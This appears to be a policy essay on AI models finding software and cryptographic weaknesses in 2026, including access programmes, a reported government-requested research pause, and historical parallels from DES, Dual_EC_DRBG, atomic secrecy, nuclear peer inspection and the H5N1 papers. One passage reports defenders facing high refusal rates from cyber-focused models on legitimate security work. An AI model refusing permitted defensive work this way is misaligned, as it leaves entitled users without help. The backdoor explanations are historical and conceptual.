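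Volunteers who maintain open-source software can get help more easily than hospitals can. OpenAI has offered free scanning to more than 1,000 projects, and Anthropic supports Alpha-Omega, which helps maintainers sort and process reports. But without more people to fix the flaws, scanning only lengthens the list of repairs. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and paid contractors. The PHP Foundation says it could not have put several people on the problem full time without its own funding. Companies that earn billions from websites built on PHP could pay for more people to do this work.

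Established security vendors may gain most. OpenAI announced partnerships with 16 major vendors when it expanded Daybreak in August, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*. A new competitor without such a partnership can't resell its own membership, because the terms of Trusted Access forbid extending it to customers. The rule is reasonable, since OpenAI couldn't otherwise tell who was using the model. A large vendor can also bring the benefits to thousands of small customers faster than OpenAI could vet them. Still, two AI companies are in effect deciding which security firms have the best tools.

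Foreign defenders have reason to worry about this too. Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries by June, but Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to certain American organisations. OpenAI's Trusted Access programme accepts applications from governments but doesn't include an exemption from data storage, so a foreign ministry that wants to check sensitive code may have to let an American company keep a record of it.

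Even approved members can lose access or face tighter safeguards in the middle of an investigation, because the developers run the models on their own servers. Refusals are the better-documented problem. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI's previous specialist model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had fulfilled only 57.3% of the requests in the company's test, and security researchers had complained. Defenders can avoid depending on the developers by running an open-weight model on their own computers, where nobody can withdraw it. But it would be some months behind the best closed models at hacking, and attackers can download it too.

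## What does the history of cryptography show?

Maintainers can patch a flaw in a program like PHP within weeks. A weakness in an encryption method takes much longer to repair, because every bank, browser and government office that uses the method has to replace it. Such a weakness also creates a conflict for the NSA, which uses encryption to protect American secrets and breaks it to read foreign ones. The NSA and outside researchers have argued on and off since the 1970s about who may look for these weaknesses and who may be told about them. The argument started again in 2026, when AI models began finding such weaknesses.

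### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, the forerunner of NIST, requested designs for a cipher that banks and civilian agencies could use. IBM submitted one. The bureau had little cryptographic expertise, so it asked the NSA to examine the design. The resulting Data Encryption Standard (DES) became official in 1977, and banks relied on it for more than two decades.

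The NSA weakened DES in one respect and helped to strengthen it in another. It weakened DES by shortening the key, the secret number that locks and unlocks a message. According to Thomas Johnson's history of the agency, which the NSA later declassified, IBM wanted a 64-bit key, the NSA wanted 48 bits, and they settled on 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could test a trillion keys a second, enough to try every 56-bit key in about 20 hours. The same machine would need seven months for 64-bit keys and less than five minutes for 48-bit ones. The NSA was one of the few organisations that could have paid for such a machine.

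The strengthened parts of DES were eight small tables. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, and in each round the tables replace groups of six bits with groups of four. IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen the tables' entries, so some researchers suspected a backdoor.

The explanation became public only in the 1990s. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli cryptographers, published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results. If a table is badly designed, some differences appear far too often, and the pattern reveals parts of the key. DES resisted the attack surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the cipher at IBM, explained in 1994 that his team had known of the attack by 1974 and had designed the tables to withstand it. They made sure that, for any difference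 between two inputs to a table, no single output difference could occur in more than a quarter of cases. The NSA also knew of the attack, and after talks with the agency, IBM kept its design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed a method that worked against many other ciphers.

It isn't clear how much of the tables' strength came from the NSA. Walter Tuchman, who led IBM's team, insisted that the agency had dictated nothing. His colleague Alan Konheim remembered sending the tables to Washington and getting different ones back. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 1978 that the NSA had helped indirectly with the tables and had convinced IBM that the shorter key was long enough.

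The researchers' suspicion was reasonable even though the help was real. Anybody could calculate how much the shorter key weakened DES, but for 13 years after DES became official, nobody outside could see how the tables strengthened it. The secrecy harmed designers of other ciphers, who didn't know what to guard against, but not people who used DES, whose tables were already strong. In 1987 engineers at the Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL, which turned out to be very vulnerable to differential cryptanalysis. The short key eventually mattered too. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

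### The quarrel over public research

The NSA could influence DES because the standards bureau had asked for its help, but university researchers had not asked for it. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman published public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper is listening. The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA, which became the best-known public-key method.

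In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose journals and conferences carried much of this work, to warn that publishing it could break the law on arms exports, which covered cryptography. Meyer signed as an ordinary member of the institute, but a journalist at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own, and the Senate committee agreed. The letter still led MIT to stop mailing copies of the RSA paper for a time. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two of his students' papers himself because Stanford's lawyers thought a professor would be safer than a student if the government prosecuted. In 1978 the Justice Department privately advised that using the export rules to stop such papers would probably be unconstitutional.

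Patent law gave the NSA another way to intervene. A 1951 law lets the government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, and an inventor who discloses it can face up to two years in prison. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device. Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, received one for a voice scrambler. The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly. The government lifted Davida's order within two months and Nicolai's by the autumn.

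Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion. In a speech in January 1979, he argued that open publication could help foreign governments protect their messages and reveal how the United States protected its own. He raised the possibility of a law to restrict some papers, but also asked academics for a dialogue. The dialogue began badly in 1980, when the National Science Foundation told Adleman that it would not pay for the cryptographic part of his research and that the NSA wanted to pay for it instead. Adleman refused, fearing that the agency would then control what he published.

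The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a Public Cryptography Study Group in response to Inman's appeal. Baum was one of its two chairmen. The other members came mostly from mathematical and computing societies, and the NSA's general counsel took part. In February 1981 the group rejected a law and proposed voluntary prepublication review, in which authors would send the NSA their papers at about the time they sent them to colleagues. If the agency objected to a passage, it would explain why, as far as secrecy allowed. If the two sides disagreed, a five-person committee would give advice, but the author could still publish.

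Davida, also a member, was the only one to dissent. He called restraints unnecessary and thought they would scare people away from a field that businesses and private citizens increasingly needed, while foreign researchers would carry on anyway. He thought the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of everyone else.

Little came of the scheme. By most accounts, authors sent in dozens of papers in the first few years, and the NSA asked for changes to only a handful. Those exchanges were mostly private, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the changes had protected anything. The scheme faded because it offered authors little in return for their trouble. The field was also becoming international, with a world association from 1982, and a cryptographer in Belgium or Israel had no reason to consult the NSA. The agency also couldn't reliably keep a paper from circulating. In 1989, Xerox sent it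 a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work had worried Stanford's lawyers, and the agency asked the company not to publish it. An outside reviewer passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

### Clipper and Dual_EC_DRBG

In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an NSA cipher called Skipjack. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves. Skipjack was secret, so the government invited five outside experts, including Tuchman, to examine it. They found no significant weakness, but this didn't satisfy people who objected to the government holding the keys.

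In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a fault in the mechanism that gave police access to Clipper calls. Each call carried a block of data identifying the chip, which the receiving chip checked with a 16-bit checksum. A caller could try random blocks until one passed, which took 65,536 attempts on average, or about 42 minutes at 38 milliseconds each. The call would stay encrypted, but the police could not use the block to find the key. Hardly anyone bought Clipper, and the government abandoned it. When the NSA published Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, in 1998, cryptographers found no practical way to break it. As with DES, the agency had supplied a sound cipher with a feature that users had good reason to reject.

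To replace DES, NIST instead ran an open competition, starting in 1997, in which cryptographers from around the world attacked each other's designs in public. Two Belgians won, and their cipher became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), now the most widely used cipher of its type.

NIST was less careful with a random number generator that it standardised in 2006. Software makes keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The NSA had promoted the generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, and supplied its two fixed values, P and Q. They are points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object on which it is easy to multiply a point by a number but practically impossible to work back from the result to the number. In simplified form, the generator works like this:

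1. It holds a secret number *s*. It calculates *s*Q and releases all but 16 bits of the result as random output.
2. It calculates *s*P, which gives the next secret number.

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *e* for which P = *e*Q. They see some output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits until they have *s*Q, and multiply it by *e*. Since *e*(*s*Q) = *s*(*e*Q) = *s*P, they now have the generator's next secret number and can predict everything after it.

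Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a conference in August 2007. They couldn't tell whether anybody knew *e*, because the NSA hadn't shown how it chose the points. NIST kept the generator in its standard anyway. In September 2013, newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to put weaknesses into encryption standards, apparently including this one. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and it later withdrew it. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly adding a flaw.

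Attackers can also take over a backdoor that someone else created. In 2015 the network-equipment maker Juniper discovered that intruders had altered the software of its firewalls, which used Dual_EC_DRBG. One change replaced Q with a different point, which could have let the intruders read encrypted traffic.

NIST's outside advisers told it in 2014 to hire more cryptographers so that it could make its own judgements. Michael Wertheimer, then the NSA's research director, wrote in 2015 that his agency's failure to drop the Dual_EC_DRBG generator after 2007 was "regrettable". Distrust of the NSA continued after this apology. The agency proposed two new ciphers, Simon and Speck, as international standards, but delegates to the International Organization for Standardization dropped them in 2018, although nobody had shown either cipher to be broken. Several of the objections came from allied countries,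 whose experts cited Dual_EC_DRBG.

### Three sets of findings in 2026

Secure websites mostly rely on RSA or elliptic curves to agree on keys. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary computers can, would break both. NIST has therefore standardised post-quantum methods, which are based on different mathematics, and organisations have begun the slow process of switching to them.

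In July 2026 Anthropic showed that AI could find weaknesses in this kind of mathematics. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or a software update. HAWK's designers helped to verify the attack, and on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published it, they withdrew HAWK from NIST's process, according to The Hacker News (2026). The attack roughly halves the block size, which measures how hard the central calculation is. The work grows exponentially with the block size, so halving it reduces the work to about its square root. An attack that had needed 2^128 steps, far beyond any computer, would need about 2^64, which a well-funded attacker might manage.

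Anthropic also improved an attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds than the standard one. Neither result affected systems in use. The HAWK case went about as well as such a case can, because the designers learned of the fault before anyone depended on their method.

Two more sets of findings became public within three days of each other, in late November and early December, and people easily confused them.

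| Finding | What it concerns | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK attack, published in July | A candidate for a post-quantum standard | The designers withdrew it |
| Anthropic's lattice papers, published on 30 November | The mathematics behind two finished post-quantum standards | NIST remains confident in both |
| Undisclosed weaknesses, acknowledged on 2 December | Some encryption now in use, which nobody has officially named | The NSA wants a faster move to post-quantum methods |

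The lattice papers describe a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer. It slightly weakens the mathematics behind two standards but poses no present risk (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). The standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures (Eddy, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI quantum findings put future encryption under scrutiny*).

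The undisclosed weaknesses caused the alarm. In their joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that these findings "do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards". The companies were referring only to the undisclosed findings, so the statement does not contradict the lattice papers, which do concern those standards. They added that the lattice papers were unrelated to the undisclosed findings.

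On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing the research Anthropic had reported. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Christopher Soghoian (2026), an independent security expert, points out that this appears to mean the published papers. He found no mention of the private disclosures in NIST's statement. The explicit assurance that the privately disclosed weaknesses do not affect the new standards therefore comes from the two companies that found them. The government's advice to adopt those standards quickly suggests that its own experts agree.

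### What the agencies and companies have confirmed

On 2 December the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. Those systems already had a deadline of 1 January, according to Otto (2026), *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. The NSA gave a new reason for the move, saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

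*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office jointly said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the US warning. Cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti called such a warning "quite rare", as quoted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

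On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that both companies had promptly told the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were making it harder for their models, including internal ones, to help anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. They also planned to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

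Nobody has officially said which methods are affected. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume RSA and elliptic curves were both at risk. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the methods the NSA wanted removed that the problem might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256, one such curve, was "broken".

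Cryptographers use that word for any attack that beats the best known method, even if nobody could carry it out. The best known attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps. An attack that took 2^100 would be a major result, but a million machines, each doing a trillion steps a second, would still need about 40,000 years to complete it. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought that people were reading too much into the warnings. With so little information, others expected the worst, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

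### What journalists have reported about a pause

The account of what happened before December comes mainly from anonymous sources. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately warned the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics that could break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. VandeHei couldn't establish whether all three paused it.

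In a Reuters story published the same day, which appears in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two people familiar with the matter said that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic had been waiting since October, and both said Google had nearly stopped in November. The NSA was also considering rules for future work, including security clearances for sensitive research and a "first look" at important findings. Reuters couldn't determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

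The NSA also said in its statement of 8 December that it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). DiMolfetta found that the agency had not answered whether it had asked for a pause. Its statement about slowing AI doesn't settle that question, because an agency could truthfully say that it isn't slowing AI while asking three companies to stop one kind of research.

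The companies' public remarks are mixed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". But in their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The request probably happened, since several news organisations reported it and nobody has directly denied it. How long the pause lasted and how strictly each company observed it are much less certain.

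### How far the comparison holds

In the 1970s the intelligence agencies were years ahead in cryptography. Britain's signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, invented public-key cryptography before Stanford and MIT did, and kept it secret until 1997. In 2026 the companies had to tell the NSA what they had found. The agency may already have known, as it did when IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis. Soghoian regards whether it knew as the most important question and notes that only people with access to classified information can answer it. VandeHei reports that the news "spooked" the NSA, but that doesn't show the weakness was new to the agency, which would also be alarmed if companies were about to expose one it had been using.

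The gap between one group's discovery and a rival's now seems to be much shorter. James Ellis at GCHQ had the idea of public-key cryptography in 1970, six years before Diffie and Hellman published it. His colleague Clifford Cocks found the equivalent of RSA in 1973, four years before researchers at MIT did. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for at least 16 years. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in encryption within months of each other, though they haven't said whether the weaknesses were the same.

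One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. A two-month pause would use up about two thirds of such a lead. The estimates are for AI in general, so the gap in code-breaking could be wider or narrower, but they make Davida's objection stronger than it was in 1981. Soghoian puts the objection more bluntly: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

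The best reply to Soghoian is that China might steal the findings before it could discover them itself. That is a good reason to keep them on isolated computers and show them to few people. It's a weaker reason to stop the research, unless the companies can't protect what they find.

Delaying publication has a clearer purpose now than it had in 1981. The NSA wanted to review cryptography papers indefinitely then, whereas new weaknesses need to stay secret only until people have replaced the old methods. How much delay helps depends on what the cryptography protects. A forged signature on a software update is useful only while computers still accept the old kind of signature, so the attack fails if they have already switched. Delay helps less with messages that have already been recorded, and the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. If a spy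 agency recorded a diplomatic cable in 2026 that has to stay secret until 2036, an attack discovered in 2029 exposes it almost as badly as one discovered in 2027.

Unlike withholding a finding, pausing research can also leave flaws in the replacement methods undiscovered. These methods are new, and people will trust them with nearly everything. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, because the world is in the middle of choosing its new methods. If one of them has a serious flaw, it's far better to learn of it before everybody has switched. The HAWK attack is an example of such an early discovery, and a pause covering all AI work on cryptography would have prevented that discovery.

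The comparison with 1981 is least useful for judging whether restraint can work. The NSA then needed hundreds of academics in many countries to cooperate, and any of them could publish anyway. In 2026 it could ask three employers, who control both the researchers and the models they use. Such a request can be very effective as long as no other company has comparable models. The companies can also make their models refuse to help customers break encryption, whereas in 1981 nobody could withhold the tools a mathematician needed.

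Cryptographers in 1981 had protections that researchers at AI companies do not appear to have. The study group published its proposal together with Davida's dissent, and the proposal gave authors a committee they could appeal to and the right to ignore its advice. The public learned of the 2026 request from leaks, and no comparable way to appeal has come to light. Foreign staff have the most to lose. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work because it had been classified.

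Something similar happened in 1987, when the US government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by Shamir and two other Israelis. They had already presented the work abroad. The NSA reportedly stepped in on the researchers' side, and the government withdrew the order within days.

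## What do nuclear physics and biology show?

Nuclear physicists tried to hide results from an enemy in 1939, before cryptographers considered doing so, and biologists argued in 2011 over whether to hide theirs. Nuclear power companies and DNA manufacturers have also found ways to tell each other about dangerous faults without making them public.

### The physicists' silence

In January 1939, news reached New York that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, the resulting chain reaction might power or destroy a city. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had feared this since 1933 and wanted physicists to keep such work among themselves. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!", as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant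 playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant preparing for it.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work in Paris. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered proposing that nobody should publish if uranium turned out to release neutrons. In Weart's summary of the letter, he was much vaguer, telling Joliot that "perhaps" something should be done and that he might send a cable later. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days afterwards and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, so in March the French published their finding that splitting uranium does release neutrons.

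German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia that same month, and Szilard's friends tried again with a better plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would wait to print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Leading British physicists agreed. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted the majority's wish, and his group asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers.

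Joliot refused in early April. He pointed to an American press report about neutrons from uranium, which seemed to show that the secret was out, though the report concerned a harmless side effect and the laboratory involved had promised to keep quiet in future. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's account, attributes the refusal to a single letter in the *Physical Review*. Weart finds deeper reasons. Joliot believed in open science and needed to be first in order to raise money for nuclear power. He also couldn't believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees. A letter from Fermi or Niels Bohr might have persuaded him.

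Two weeks later his team published an estimate that each split released three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Several of them alerted the British and German governments, which began to support research.

The second attempt, in 1940, went better. By then Europe was at war, and Fermi's group had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, could serve as the moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a reactor can run. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but a senior colleague persuaded him to do so. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton wrote a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new element, later named plutonium, that would undergo fission. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication.

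The US government did almost nothing. At a meeting in April, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Then, on 15 June, the *Physical Review* published the discovery of neptunium, the first step towards plutonium. Its discoverers hadn't noticed the connection with fission. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just joined a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, had already begun asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group would pass each paper around by mail, release the harmless ones and show the others only to a few people who needed them. Journals would eventually publish the withheld papers with their original dates and a note on the authors' public spirit.

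Within weeks, Breit's committee had stopped the publication of sensitive American research on fission. The committee had no legal power, but nearly every important American physics paper went through one journal, and its editor supported the committee. The reviewers of cryptography papers in the 1980s had no such help from editors. Szilard also told officials that young physicists without a reputation, who would lose the most by not publishing, should be compensated, such as with extra salary.

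Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. But the secrecy may have mattered less than this suggests. By 1941 another German physicist had shown that impurities could explain the wrong result, and the army stayed with heavy water partly because pure graphite looked expensive. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had worked out a method similar to Turner's for making a bomb by July 1940. Germany also never made the huge industrial effort that a bomb required.

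In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. Still, the physicists who withheld their papers probably gained some time and gave up little. According to APS News (2024), the army told the *Physical Review* in 1946 that it wished to relax wartime secrecy where this was safe, and Turner's paper finally appeared that year.

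### Secret from the moment of creation

By 1946 military control had replaced the voluntary system, and Congress had to decide what should come next. Much information about the bomb was already public. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes how young physicists at the University of Pennsylvania set out to reconstruct the physics of the bomb from pre-war papers and the official Smyth report. By design, none of them was an expert in the topic he presented.

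The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 nevertheless created an unusually broad kind of secret, called "restricted data". It covers information on how to make or use nuclear weapons, produce the material for them, or use that material to generate power. Ordinary classification requires an official's decision, but restricted data is secret as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone, and stays secret until the government releases it. Lawyers call it "born secret". The act's 1954 version is still in force. The government can prosecute people who disclose restricted data and can ask a court to block its publication. Anthropic also needed an approved list of warning signs for its nuclear classifier because of this category.

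The main test of this power came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, wrote an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a small monthly magazine in Wisconsin. He had used public sources, interviews and authorised tours of weapons factories. The Energy Department saw a draft and offered to rewrite it, but the magazine refused. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, forbade publication. He accepted that the article was not a guide to building a bomb at home but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner.

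The ban lasted about six months. In May a researcher for the magazine's side found a report on bomb design on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, because officials had declassified it by mistake. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur who had pieced together much the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and the article appeared in November. No higher court ruled on whether the government may treat a private person's own ideas as secret.

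Congress had given the government far more power than Breit ever had, but the government still could not keep the idea secret once several people could work it out. This mattered less than it might have, because a bomb also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make and require factories that governments can watch for. Someone who learns of a flaw in widely used software or encryption may need only a computer to exploit it, so preventing misuse depends much more on keeping the flaw secret.

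### Peer inspection after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, two days after Judge Warren forbade publication of the *Progressive* article, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. A stuck valve let cooling water escape, and the operators misread what was happening. A similar accident had happened at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, without serious damage, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the Pennsylvania operators.

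The nuclear industry formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of President Carter's panel on the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO sends a team to each American nuclear plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who watch the operators at work, question managers and grade the plant. INPO shares its report with the company but not the public. It announces the grades at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives, so a badly run company has to face its peers. Between inspections, it circulates warnings about faults and near misses.

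GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, found that INPO had no legal authority over the power companies. The companies do face pressure from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can fine a plant or shut it down, and from insurers, who care about INPO's grades. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, writes that it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside INPO. He attributes the companies' enthusiasm for INPO to the Price-Anderson Act. Under the act, if an accident at one plant costs more than its own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors have to contribute, up to a limit that is now more than $150 million per reactor. Each company therefore has a direct financial interest in the safety of other companies' plants, including the worst-run.

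INPO privately criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect until the regulator put pressure on the company. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a scathing assessment to the company's board of directors, and the company's top executives left in 1988.

In *Hostages of Each Other*, a study of the industry after the accident, Rees judges its self-regulation a surprising success. The plants certainly improved. In 1980 American reactors produced about 56% of the electricity they could have produced running non-stop, and in 2000 about 88%. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor each year to fewer than one. INPO's contribution is much harder to determine, because the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, weak plants closed, and in the 1990s companies that specialised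 in nuclear power began buying others' reactors. INPO also inspected every plant, so there are no uninspected plants for comparison.

INPO's inspectors can also miss things. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole almost through the reactor's steel lid over several years, without INPO or the NRC noticing. And because INPO's reports are confidential, the public can't check whether it is too gentle with its members. A campaign group sued to obtain the reports, but in 1992 an appeals court let the NRC keep secret those that INPO gave it voluntarily. INPO had argued, plausibly, that plant staff would stop speaking frankly if their words became public. INPO and the NRC remain close, and are jointly credited with preparing the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), on nuclear safety.

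Other industries have found INPO hard to copy. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman said it would have to supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported. The oil industry set up a safety centre in 2011 but placed it inside its main lobbying organisation, although the commission had wanted it to be independent.

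An AI version would face competition between developers, an obstacle that the power companies largely escaped. In 1979 most of them sold electricity in their own territories and seldom lost customers to one another, so an engineer from Ohio could inspect a plant in Georgia without learning much that his employer could use. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see exactly what OpenAI would like to know, so the inspectors would probably have to come from outside the leading developers. Because AI developers also have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act, an accident at one company might even win customers for the others.

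### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, separately altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 rarely spreads from person to person, but by February 2013 it had killed 364 of the 615 people known to have caught it. The work suggested that the virus could one day cause a pandemic, which health agencies needed to know, but it might also show somebody how to start one.

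The US government had paid for both projects but didn't realise how sensitive the results were until the researchers had submitted them to *Science* and *Nature*. It asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, for advice. That autumn the board recommended, for the first time, publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, and the government had no power over the journals. The editors agreed to consider leaving out the details only if flu researchers and health officials who needed them could still get them, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012).

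After months of trying, officials still hadn't found a way to arrange this when the board met again at the end of March 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* describes the obstacles. Nobody had settled who would keep the details, who would qualify to see them, or what would happen to a scientist who passed them on. Many of the people who needed the details worked abroad, in countries where the virus was circulating. Under an international agreement, countries that supply flu samples are supposed to share in the benefits of the research, and the World Health Organization (WHO) feared that some would stop sending samples if Americans withheld the results.

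Export law caused a further difficulty. Ordinary academic research is exempt from American export controls, but can lose this exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. A university might then need a licence to discuss the work with a foreign scientist in its own laboratory. Fouchier had also already described his findings at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so they were no longer completely secret.

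In February 2012 a WHO meeting recommended full publication. The following month the American board reversed its advice after receiving revised papers, new data on how the virus was evolving, and a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some clarifications. Most members thought that the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, and that the papers would therefore be of little immediate use to an attacker. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus appeared to be both. They also doubted that health agencies could soon use the details, because flu monitoring systems were too weak.

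It isn't clear how much the failure to arrange controlled access influenced the vote. The board did not rank its reasons, and one dissenter complained that the whole process was flawed. In the same document, the members agreed that a mechanism for controlled access was still badly needed. The government decided this was not feasible for these two papers, and both appeared that spring and summer. *Nature* said it would not consider removing key details from papers in future, while *Science* supported an international system for sharing such details with people who needed to know.

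Flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to stop experiments of this kind for 60 days, a pause that lasted a year. The government also told its agencies to look for dangerous projects before the results came in. The National Institutes of Health checked 785 projects on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins and picked out 10 for special handling, seven of them on influenza. Precautions are easier to agree on at that stage than after a finished paper has been submitted to a journal.

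Many people compared the pause with one that biologists adopted in 1974, when they first learned to move genes between organisms. In February 1975, about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California to decide when it would be safe to continue. They ranked experiments by risk and set precautions for each level, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms. The Congressional Research Service notes that their agreement became the starting point for official rules on research.

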